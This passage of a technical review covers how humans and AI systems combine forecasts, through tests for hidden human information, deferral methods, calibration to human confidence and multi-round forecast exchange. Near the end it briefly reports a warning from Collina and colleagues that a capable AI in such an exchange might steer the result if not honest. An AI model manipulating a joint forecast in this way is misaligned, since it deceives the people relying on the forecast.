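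None of these newer studies tests radiologists on the cases that a leading medical system can't tell apart. Radiologists clearly added information to several older or smaller models, but how much they add to the best current software is still unknown.

### Guessing from photographs who escaped

The third set of judges had no special training. In *Escape The Room*, a group has an hour to escape a locked room by solving puzzles, and afterwards the venue offers to take a photograph. For *Algorithmic and human prediction of success in human collaboration from visual features* (2021), Saveski, Awad and colleagues collected 43,113 of these photographs from four US venues. About 42% of the groups had escaped. The groups held up signs such as "winners!" or "losers". The researchers used the signs to label the outcomes, then blurred them before showing the photographs to the judges.

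In the main comparison, 400 participants each judged ten photographs from a set of 1,000. Some had first practised on 4, 8 or 12 other photographs, seeing the unblurred version after each guess:

| Practice photographs | Accuracy on the test photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| 4 | 64.5% |
| 8 | 64.0% |
| 12 | 67.4% |

The differences between 4, 8 and 12 practice photographs were not statistically significant. The best of five standard machine-learning models was correct about 72% of the time. It used only features that software had extracted from the photographs, such as the number of people, their estimated ages and how much they smiled.

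On 37% of the photographs, only one of the two was right, the best-trained participants or the best model. Saveski and colleagues suggest that combining people and models could therefore improve accuracy. But this disagreement is weak evidence by itself, because only the participants were right on about 16% of the photographs, and someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the model's mistakes, or about 14% of all photographs.

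Alur and colleagues used the data for a more careful test. Their class F contained all regression trees with at most five questions about 33 features of each photograph, and LSBoost again produced the forecasts and the sets. The model was right 72.2% of the time on new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. The test photographs fell into three sets of 259, 309 and 292, and the other sets were empty. Within each of the three, the guesses of all four groups of participants, including those without practice, were correlated with the outcome.

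These three sets may not be indistinguishable, because some tree in F might still predict the outcome within them on new photographs. The model had apparently fitted chance patterns in its training data. In all three sets, it forecast a chance of escape of either at most 10% or at least 90%. A well-calibrated model with forecasts this extreme would be right at least 90% of the time, but this one was right only 72.2% of the time.

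This matters because, as Saveski and colleagues found, participants relied mostly on how much the group was smiling, which is also one of the model's features. If the model had used smiles badly, participants who noticed them would seem to add information within the sets. A simple check would be to add a flexible model of smiling and the other features to the comparison and see whether the participants' guesses still helped.

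The participants also saw things that the 33 features leave out, such as posture. This information is hidden relative to those features, but it is visible in the photograph, so a model that worked from the image might learn to use it. Saveski and colleagues mention such models but chose not to use them.

The task is also unusual because the venues took the photographs after the game. A group may be smiling because it escaped, so the judges were partly recognising the effects of the outcome. The researchers say they use "prediction" in this looser sense. The results may not apply to judging a group's chances before it starts.

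By themselves, the correlations within the sets don't show how much a combined forecast would improve on the model's 72.2%. The improvement also depends on how well the analyst's regression reflects the strength of the participants' guesses, which were individually unreliable.

Other researchers have since applied the swapping test in new settings. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers who decide which students to help, and whose help may change how those students do.

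## From the presence of information to its value in a decision

The emergency physicians' decisions contained extra information that was easy to detect, but adding it to the forecasts did not significantly improve them. Even a clear improvement in forecasts has no practical value to a hospital if it would treat the same patients anyway.

### One opinion at four cut-offs

Suppose an algorithm gives every patient in a group an 80% chance of harm, and 80 out of 100 do come to harm. A physician examines each patient and predicts harm or no harm. The physician is right about 70% of the patients who will come to harm and 70% of those who won't.

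Of every 100 patients, the physician predicts harm for 62, and 56 of these come to harm. The physician predicts no harm for the other 38, and 24 of these come to harm. The risk is therefore about 90% after a prediction of harm and 63% after a prediction of no harm. Forecasting these two figures, instead of the overall rate of 80% for every patient, lowers the mean squared error from 0.16 to about 0.143.

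ExpertTest would easily detect the physician's information. Among 500 pairs of these patients, about 93 would contain two patients who differ in both prediction and outcome, and the physician would be right in about 78 of those 93.

But if the hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 50%, it will treat all 100 patients whatever the physician thinks, because even 63% is above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 70%, the physician's opinion changes the decision for 38 patients.

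The right cut-off depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let an unnecessary treatment cost t and a missed patient cost 1 − t. For a patient with risk p, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p)t and no treatment has an expected cost of p(1 − t), so treatment is better when p is above t. These are the total costs for 100 patients:

| Cut-off, t | Using the algorithm alone | Always following the physician | Making the best use of both |
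|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 14.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 |

The physician's opinion has value only at cut-offs between 63% and 90%. Its value is greatest at 80%, where the algorithm alone gives the hospital no reason to prefer either choice. At 50% and 95%, a hospital that followed the physician's opinion would do worse than one that ignored it.

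If we average the value of the physician's opinion over every cut-off from 0 to 1 and double the result, we get exactly the reduction in squared error, 0.017 per patient. Because this reduction is based on an average, the same small figure can mean a large gain for a hospital that uses one cut-off and none for a hospital that uses another.

Two signals can also be valuable together when neither is useful alone. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their mistakes are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1%. If doctors treat only when the probability is above 50%, neither party's flags have any value without the other's.

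### The payoff of an ideal user

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn this reasoning into a general measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They start with a payoff S(d, Y), which scores a decision d once we know the outcome Y. They then imagine an ideal user who sees a signal V, knows exactly how V relates to the outcome, and always makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. This user's average payoff is

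R(V) = E[S(d*(V), Y)]

where d*(V) is the ideal user's decision. If D stands for one party's decisions, the value of adding V to them is

R(D, V) − R(D)

In the hospital example, D is the algorithm's forecast and V is the physician's opinion. The added value of the physician's opinion per 100 patients is 2.6 at a cut-off of 70% and zero at 50%. Swapping D and V gives the value of adding the algorithm to the physician.

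This measure holds one party's decisions fixed rather than the recorded data, so, like the encompassing regression, it can't distinguish hidden information from a better reading of the same record. It also depends on how much detail the decisions preserve. When Guo and colleagues compared AI models with radiologists' written reports, they used software to reduce each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". Some of the information the models appeared to add may have been in the full reports.

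To estimate the added value, an analyst uses past cases to train one model that predicts the outcome from D alone and another that predicts it from D and V. For each past case held out of training, the analyst finds the best decision according to each model and looks up the payoff that decision would have earned. The average difference between the two payoffs is the estimate.

The estimate also depends on the type of model. For one set of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated the value of the image, measured by squared error, as 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient-boosted trees. They prove that the estimation error has an upper limit, which falls as the model's probabilities become better calibrated. But this limit covers only errors that one could fix by consistently replacing one decision with another. For example, a model that gives everyone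 the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated value of any signal under that model would be zero.

Often nobody can say exactly what the payoff is. For example, doctors may worry more about a missed diagnosis in a young patient than in an old one. For yes-or-no outcomes, Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the value of a signal at every cut-off, as in the table above. Any payoff is equivalent to some weighted mixture of these cut-off problems, so a signal that is worth more at every cut-off is worth more for every decision. In the X-ray data, the Vision Transformer kept its small lead over the other four models at all the cut-offs they checked. In other cases, one signal may be better at low cut-offs and another at high ones, so neither is better for every decision.

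### How much of the value people use

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Participants first stated their confidence without help, then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise their answer. The possible value is what an ideal user would gain from the human answers, the AI's predictions and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

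| Signal | Approximate share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| People's first answers | 15% |
| People's answers after seeing the AI's prediction | 30% |
| The AI's predictions | 65% |

If participants had copied the AI's prediction, the value of their final answers would have more than doubled. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the ideal user corrects for it when interpreting the answers. Participants lost information that had been on their screens when they revised their answers.

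A similar gap appears in data on four other tasks, in which 1,088 people gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. The fall in their squared error was between about an eighth and three-eighths of the value that the AI could have added:

| Task | Value the AI could add | Actual fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
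| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the available value predicts how much people improve. Four tasks provide little evidence for this, and people gained more than twice as much on Cities as on Census, even though the AI could add less on Cities.

### Showing people what the AI adds

They also tested in an experiment whether a better explanation would help people use the AI's information. Each of 421 participants estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers relabelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that people could not interpret them.

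One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Measured by mean squared error, the six-feature model could improve people's own estimates about 1.8 times as much as the four-feature model could.

Some participants saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which shows how many dollars each feature added to the estimate or took away from it. A third group saw SHAP with highlights on the features from which the AI got information that people tended to miss. The researchers had worked out where to put the highlights from other people's unaided estimates. The table shows how far the AI's help reduced the participants' average percentage error, in percentage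 points:

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, the highlights helped significantly more than SHAP alone or no explanation. With the four-feature model, the group that saw highlights improved least. The paper also states that the model with more to add helped people more, but in its own test the difference across all explanations was not significant (reductions of 6.24 and 5.96 points, p = 0.555). Without highlights, people did slightly better with the model that had less to add.

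The p-values of 0.002 and 0.010 also make the evidence for the highlights look stronger than it is. The tests count a participant's 12 answers as 12 independent observations, although some people may respond more than others to AI advice on every house. The disguised features guaranteed that the AI had something to add. In real work, a person may also have information the AI lacks, and a highlight could draw their attention away from it.

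### Who is better alone

The finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that combinations on average do worse than the better party alone hides large differences between experiments. They measured effects by Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation:

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
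| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One set of experiments used the same interface and the same kind of participants for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People classified 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, but the experiments did not test this.

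The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. AI has improved a great deal since then, so there are probably now more tasks of the kind where the AI is better alone and involving a person lowered performance.

People might do better with more practice. Berger and colleagues report that the typical experiment had no practice cases and about 30 real ones. They also link feedback to better results, but only tentatively. In the three studies where they could follow participants from case to case, people learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. A physician who finds out a patient's outcome weeks later, or never, has less chance to learn.

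### Radiologists with and without help

An experiment with radiologists measured the value of hidden information directly, by giving it to them in some cases and withholding it in others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists for the probability that chest X-rays showed certain abnormalities. The radiologists always saw the image, and sometimes also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had used only images. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists, who had seen the histories, as the correct answer.

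The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%, so it contained useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's probabilities had no significant effect on average error, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's answer brought the radiologists' answers 18% closer to it, so they had not ignored it.

The average effect combines gains and losses in accuracy. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and it made radiologists less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who were initially unsure benefited, while those who were initially confident that nothing was wrong did worse. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

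There was something to gain from combining the two. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, and a formula that combined its probabilities with those of radiologists who had seen the history reached 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues explain the failure to achieve this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before)

The odds are the probability of an abnormality divided by the probability of none. The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's answer is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal user has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what they already know. In the model that best fits the radiologists, they give the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion (b is less than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect".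 They also treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both looked at the same X-ray.

If d is 1, which is close to the estimate, giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse. The radiologist's belief then moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the radiologist changes a decision, an ideal user would too.

Treating shared evidence as independent can do harm. Suppose an abnormality has a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. The radiologist sees the shadow and arrives at 50%. The AI responds only to the same shadow, so its answer adds no information. A radiologist who treats it as independent confirmation multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 80%. A radiologist with b = 0.5 would multiply by 2 the second time and arrive at 67%, so underweighting the AI can partly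 protect against double counting.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, and the physician Eric Topol have also argued for clearly separating the two roles. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have found gains more reliably when a formula combines separate human and AI judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives an example from more than 2,100 short case descriptions.

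### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out when such double counting, or "correlation neglect", outweighs the value of the AI's information. For squared error, they show that

gain from the AI's help = value of the AI's information to an ideal user − penalty for misusing it

In the model, the human and the AI each average clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how accurate both parties are but treats the two sets of clues as independent.

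Accuracy here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a signal's error. Let the human's signal have a precision of 1, and let the quantity itself have a variance of 1 before anyone sees a clue. With an overlap of two-thirds, the paper's formulas give these squared errors:

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human who double counts, with the AI | Ideal user of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
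| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

The weakest AI makes the human perform worse, though an ideal user would benefit from it. The human and the middle AI do better together than either does alone. The strongest AI does better alone than with a human who double counts.

If the overlap is below one-half, an AI of any precision improves on the human alone. Above one-half, the AI has to exceed a minimum precision, which rises with the overlap. Above a higher limit, three-quarters for the precisions in this example, a human who double counts can't do better with the AI than the better of the two would do alone.

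Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This doesn't follow when people have enough information that the AI can't get. In the paper's model, the AI can draw on only some of the clues, which limits its precision. Suppose its precision is 1 after it has used all the clues available to it, so a better algorithm trained on the same clues could not improve it. The human has a precision of 2.4, of which only 0.4 comes from clues the AI also has. The squared error is 0.50 for the AI alone, 0.29 for the human alone and 0.27 for the human with the AI, even if the human counts the shared clues twice.

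### When the AI's quality is uncertain

People may also hold back from relying on an AI because they don't know how good its answers are. Byun and Wilder's guarantee for people in this position applies when the decision-maker knows how accurate the human forecast is and how closely the AI's forecasts follow the human one, but is unsure how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth.

Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the decision-maker considers possible, and let γ be the largest possible covariance between the errors of the human and the AI. Let N be the share of the variance in the human's signal that is noise. For signals with normally distributed errors, a rule that gives the AI's signal a fixed positive weight is certain to lower the squared error if and only if

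γ < δN

If δ is 0.4 and noise makes up half the variance in the human's signal, γ must be below 0.2. For a more accurate human, whose noise makes up only a tenth of the variance, γ must be below 0.04.

Byun and Wilder extend the guarantee to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule calculates cautious limits on the probability of success and overrides the human only when even those limits justify doing so. On average, this rule never does worse than the human alone. They also prove that, if the AI's signal rises steadily enough with the truth, negatively related errors are enough to guarantee lower squared error, without assuming normal distributions.

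The errors in human forecasts and those in forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 when predicting the results of 43 social-science experiments.

The ForecastBench figure probably overstates the problem. When two forecasters both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical even though neither could have known the result. Some of the correlation on yes-or-no events therefore comes from chance in the outcome, not from shared mistakes. The human forecasts in this comparison also may not be typical, since their mean squared error was 0.51, about twice that of answering 50% every time.

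Byun and Wilder tried prompting the model to correct likely human errors, argue against the obvious answer or concentrate on different information. Only the contrarian prompt on the social-science experiments made the correlation negative, at −0.34. That prompt also raised the squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.029 to 0.035. Yet combining these forecasts cautiously with the recalibrated human forecasts gave an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 using the original prompt and 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone.

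## Methods that put the human's information to use

People often combine an AI's advice badly with what they already know, so researchers have designed systems that do some of the combining for them. The designs differ in what the designer has to know about the human and in which hidden information they can use:

| Method | What the designer needs | Hidden information the method can use |
|---|---|---|
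| Regression within indistinguishable sets | Past forecasts and outcomes | Whatever makes the human's forecast covary with the outcome within a set |
| Deferral | How often the human is right about each kind of case | Whatever makes the human's own answer more accurate than the algorithm's |
| Correcting the human's answer | How the human's answers relate to outcomes | Whatever a simple function of the answer can extract |
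| Calibration to the human's confidence | Past cases with the human's confidence before seeing the AI's forecast | Whatever the stated confidence conveys |
| Forecasts for users who ignore some advice | A rough idea of when users ignore it | None; the user applies it alone |
| Exchange of forecasts | A human whose forecasts meet a demanding condition | Whatever comes out over several rounds of forecasts |

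### Deferral

A deferral system sends some cases to the human and decides the rest itself. Madras and colleagues proposed a way of training such systems in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the method on a firmer footing. Let h(X) be the algorithm's answer, and let r(X) be 1 if the system sends the case to the human and 0 if it does not. The aim is to minimise the share of wrong answers:

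E[(1 − r(X)) × 1{h(X) ≠ Y} + r(X) × 1{Ŷ ≠ Y}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Madras and colleagues used logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, instead of counting errors.

The best rule sends a case to the human when

P(Ŷ = Y | X) ≥ the probability, given X, of the likeliest outcome

The designer needs past human decisions on similar cases, but doesn't need to know what the human saw. If talking with patients makes a physician more accurate on certain kinds of records, the system will learn to defer to the physician on those records.

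Minimising the share of errors directly is computationally hard. Mozannar and Sontag instead train an ordinary classifier with "defer" as one more possible answer, which counts as correct whenever the human was correct. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the classifier's scores are proportional to the probability of each outcome and to the probability that the human is right. Choosing the answer with the highest score then minimises the share of errors. They point out that the loss function of Madras and colleagues lacks this property.

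They also argue for training the algorithm and the deferral rule together. Suppose an expert classifies one large group of cases perfectly, partly from information the algorithm lacks, and the algorithm can only draw a straight line through the data. If the algorithm is trained on all the cases, it may find a line that fits neither that group nor the rest. If it leaves that group to the expert, it can fit the remaining cases well.

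### What deferral leaves unused

Choosing who decides can waste information. Consider a set of cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart, 60% of which are positive. The human examines each case and gives one of three reports:

| Human's report | Share of cases | Positive cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 40% | 90% |
| Unsure | 20% | 60% |
| Unlikely | 40% | 30% |

The algorithm does best by calling every case positive, which is right 60% of the time. If the system defers to the human, who tosses a coin when unsure, the human is right in 0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 74% of cases. A system that uses both would follow the human's "likely" and "unlikely" and use the algorithm's prediction of positive for the unsure cases, and would be right 76% of the time.

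In this example, the human could close the gap by handing back the cases they are unsure about. That doesn't help when the human's errors are systematic. The physician in the earlier example is always right about men and always wrong about women, in a group where half of each sex comes to harm. A deferral system learns to send the men to the physician and guesses about the women, so it is right 75% of the time. Reversing the physician's answers about women would make it right every time. Deferral still does better here than a regression that treats all the patients as indistinguishable and so gives the physician's answers no weight.

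These percentages leave out a practical advantage of deferral. The human only has to look at the cases the system sends, while combining requires the human's opinion on every case where it might matter. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* used its seven sets of bleeding patients for deferral, to choose which patients needed a physician's decision.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, keep the choice of when to ask but let the system correct the answer. For each case, the system has its own forecast h and can pay a fee for an expert's answer M. If it pays, its final forecast is

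M + Δ(M − h)

where Δ is a correction that the system has to choose before it sees M. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Ordinary deferral may never consult such a model, although subtracting the bias would make it useful.

In the 60% example, correcting the human's reports more than doubles the fee below which asking is worthwhile. The algorithm's forecast of 60% has a mean squared error of 0.24. The human's uncorrected reports, coded as 1, 1/2 and 0, have an error of 0.21, so asking is worthwhile only if the fee is below 0.03. The correction Δ = 0.06 − 0.4(M − h) turns the three reports into forecasts of 90%, 60% and 30%, which lowers the error to 0.168 and raises the fee limit to 0.072.

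The system has to learn how to correct the experts' answers while it decides whether to keep asking for them. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful expert may not seem worth the fee, and if the system stops asking, it gets no more answers to learn from. Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore limits how much early losses count against an expert and favours experts who might still prove useful. They compare its total loss with that of the best choice of expert and correction within a limited class of corrections. They prove that, under their assumptions, the excess after T cases grows no faster than about √T log T, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. On four test streams, a version with cubic corrections had lower losses, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

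Other researchers combine the algorithm's probabilities with a table of how often the human gives each answer when each outcome is true, as Kerrigan and colleagues did in 2021. In the 60% example, such a table would be enough to reach 76%. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists further extensions of deferral, including systems for several experts, for experts absent from the training data, and for data with some experts' answers missing.

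### Forecasts that fit the human's confidence

In many workplaces the human makes the final decision, and the designer controls only what the AI displays. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible user may be unable to make the best decisions with calibrated probabilities, which designers are usually advised to display.

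Here is an invented example with 800 patients. The AI gives half of them a 40% chance of harm and the other half 60%, and the physician has low or high confidence that the patient is in danger:

| AI's forecast | Physician's confidence | Patients | Patients who come to harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 300 | 69 | 23% |
| 40% | High | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 60% | Low | 100 | 30 | 30% |
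| 60% | High | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 160 of the 400 patients with a 40% forecast come to harm and 240 of the 400 with a 60% forecast do. The physician's confidence is informative too. This pattern could arise if physicians readily worry about patients whose records look bad but worry about the others only when they notice something striking.

Suppose the treatment has serious side effects and is worthwhile only when the risk is above 80%. The best policy is then to treat only the 100 patients with the lower AI forecast and high physician confidence. A physician who takes a higher forecast as a reason to treat will not find this policy, because if they treat a worrying patient with a forecast of 40%, they will also treat an equally worrying one with a forecast of 60%.

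Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's forecasts aligned with the human's confidence if, apart from a small share of exceptions, the actual risk falls by no more than a small amount, α, when either party's confidence rises and the other's does not fall. With aligned forecasts, some policy that treats higher confidence as a reason to act is nearly optimal. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, that policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2.5α, or 5 percentage points of accuracy when α is 0.02. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will find this policy.

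One way to align the forecasts is to make them multicalibrated, with each level of the human's confidence as a group. In the example, the physician would state a confidence first, and the AI would then show 23%, 91%, 30% or 70%. These numbers already include the physician's information, so the physician only has to compare them with the 80% cut-off. A physician who sees 70% and raises it because of a strong personal impression would be counting the same information twice, as the radiologists in the last section did.

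Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident they were. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could revise their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. In the worst-aligned group, the actual chance of a red card could fall by up to 0.20 as the participant's and the AI's confidence rose, compared with 0.06 in the group that saw an unbiased sample.

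When participants' first guesses were wrong (judged by the majority colour of the whole pile), those in the two better-aligned groups corrected them more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. The groups also saw different cards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's forecasts. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because its members saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group, but with AI forecasts that the researchers had recalibrated to participants' confidence, using data from 302 other people. Recalibration cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the rate of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer recalibration with more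 data.

### Users who ignore some of the advice

Some users decide when to follow an algorithm. In an example from Alur and colleagues, one physician believes that a risk score gives too little weight to high blood pressure, and ignores it for patients with that condition. Another physician ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. The best score for the first physician is the most accurate one for patients without high blood pressure, and the best for the second is the most accurate one for patients under 65. With a limited class of models, these may be different scores, but the hospital wants to give every physician the same one.

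Their solution again uses indistinguishable sets. Let π(X) be 1 if a user follows the algorithm on record X and 0 otherwise, and let Π be a class of such patterns, for instance all those that a short decision tree can describe. The sets have to be indistinguishable to every pattern π in Π, and to every product f(X)π(X) of a model and a pattern. The theorem then covers a simple forecast, the average outcome in the patient's set. Among the patients in a set for whom a user follows the advice,

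error of the set average ≤ error of f + 6α / (share of the set for which the user follows the advice)

for every model f in F and every pattern π in Π.

Suppose that half of the patients in a set have high blood pressure, and that the risk is 50% for them and 20% for the rest. The set average is 35%, which is far too high for the patients without high blood pressure, for whom the first physician consults the score. Following the advice only for those patients is one of the patterns in Π, and its covariance with harm is −0.075. With α = 0.01, the set fails the condition and has to be split.

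The same reasoning proves the theorem. If π hardly covaries with the outcome, the patients for whom the user follows the advice have nearly the same average risk as the whole set. If fπ hardly covaries with it either, f can't do much better than the average among those patients. Expanding the square gives a constant of 4α, slightly better than the published 6α. With α = 0.005, the published bound allows an excess error of 0.05 for a user who follows the advice on 60% of the set. For a user who follows it on 5%, the bound is 0.6, which is too large to guarantee anything.

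The theorem doesn't cover users who override the algorithm because of hidden information, since π depends only on the record. For example, suppose the risk in a set is 30%, and the physician ignores the score for the fifth of patients who mention taking blood thinners, whose risk is 70%. The risk for everyone else is 20%, so the score of 30% is too high for every patient on whom the physician uses it. Dividing the records differently can't correct this, because they don't show who takes blood thinners.

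### Exchanging forecasts

The methods described so far use one report from the human. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) let the two parties, Alice and Bob, respond to each other. Each sees different features of a case and never shows them to the other. Alice makes a forecast, Bob replies with his own, Alice revises hers, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. Both then learn the outcome and go on to the next case.

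This example of what the extra rounds can add is simplified from one that Collina and colleagues use to prove that interaction is sometimes necessary. The outcome Y and a nuisance variable N are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Alice sees N and Bob sees the sum Y + N.

| Alice sees N | Bob sees Y + N | Alice's first forecast | Bob's reply | Alice's second forecast | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
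| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

On her own, Alice knows nothing about the outcome and always forecasts 50%, so no formula that combines her first forecast with Bob's can improve on Bob's alone. But when Bob replies with 50%, Alice can infer that his sum is 1 and subtract N. A test for hidden information would find none in her first forecasts and a great deal in her second ones. The result therefore depends on what the forecaster heard before forecasting.

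For the general guarantee, Alice and Bob don't have to be perfect reasoners, but their forecasts must have no "swap regret". Take all the cases in which Alice forecast some value v. For each model h in a class that uses only her features, her forecasts must satisfy

sum of (v − Y)² over these cases ≤ sum of (h(x) − Y)² over the same cases

In other words, she couldn't have done better by swapping all her forecasts of v for the output of one of her models. During a conversation, this has to hold separately for each forecast Bob might have made just before. Bob has to meet the same condition with his own models. Real forecasters can meet it only approximately, and the theorems allow for small violations.

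These conditions bring Alice's and Bob's forecasts closer together. Whenever Alice's new forecasts differ from Bob's latest ones, the squared error falls by roughly the average squared difference between them. The error can't fall below zero, so large differences can't continue in every round. Ignoring learning errors, 500 rounds guarantee at least one in which no more than 10% of forecasts differ by 0.1 or more from the other party's last forecast.

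At that point, we can group the cases by their forecast. Within a group, neither Alice's models nor Bob's can do much better than the forecast, so each group resembles a set indistinguishable to both. Collina and colleagues also have a version for a fixed population of cases, which extends the boosting algorithm LSBoost to two parties.

Showing that the forecasts are as good as those from pooled data requires a "weak learning" condition. Whenever a joint model, which uses both parties' features, beats a constant forecast, at least one party must have a model of its own that beats the constant by some smaller margin. If this condition holds and neither party can improve on the forecast within any group, no joint model can either. The final forecasts are then nearly as accurate as the best joint model in the chosen class.

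Linear models with bounded weights meet the condition. A joint linear model is the sum of a part that uses Alice's features and a part that uses Bob's, so if the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. But when each part lies between −1 and 1, a joint improvement of 0.1 in squared error guarantees an individual improvement of only 0.1²/16, or about 0.0006.

The worst-case guarantee also improves very slowly as cases accumulate. For linear models, the upper bound on the total excess error grows with the number of cases T as T^(55/56), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average excess per case therefore falls as T^(−1/56), and halving it takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many cases. The error may fall much faster on ordinary data, but the theorem doesn't show how much faster.

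A physician would struggle to meet the conditions. If the physician and the AI each choose from ten possible forecasts, there are 100 combinations to get right in each round. An analyst could use past cases to correct a physician's miscalibration, but could not check whether the physician might have made better use of observations that nobody recorded. Collina and colleagues leave empirical tests to future work and suggest starting with pairs of AI models, because realistic tests with people may be difficult. They also assume that both parties are honest, and warn that a capable AI might otherwise steer the result.

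Some newer methods require less from the human. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person gives a set of possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses, without attaching probabilities. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the AI revises such a set to add correct answers the person missed without removing correct ones the person included. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) extends the exchange of forecasts to networks of learners.

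### When neither party can see anything alone

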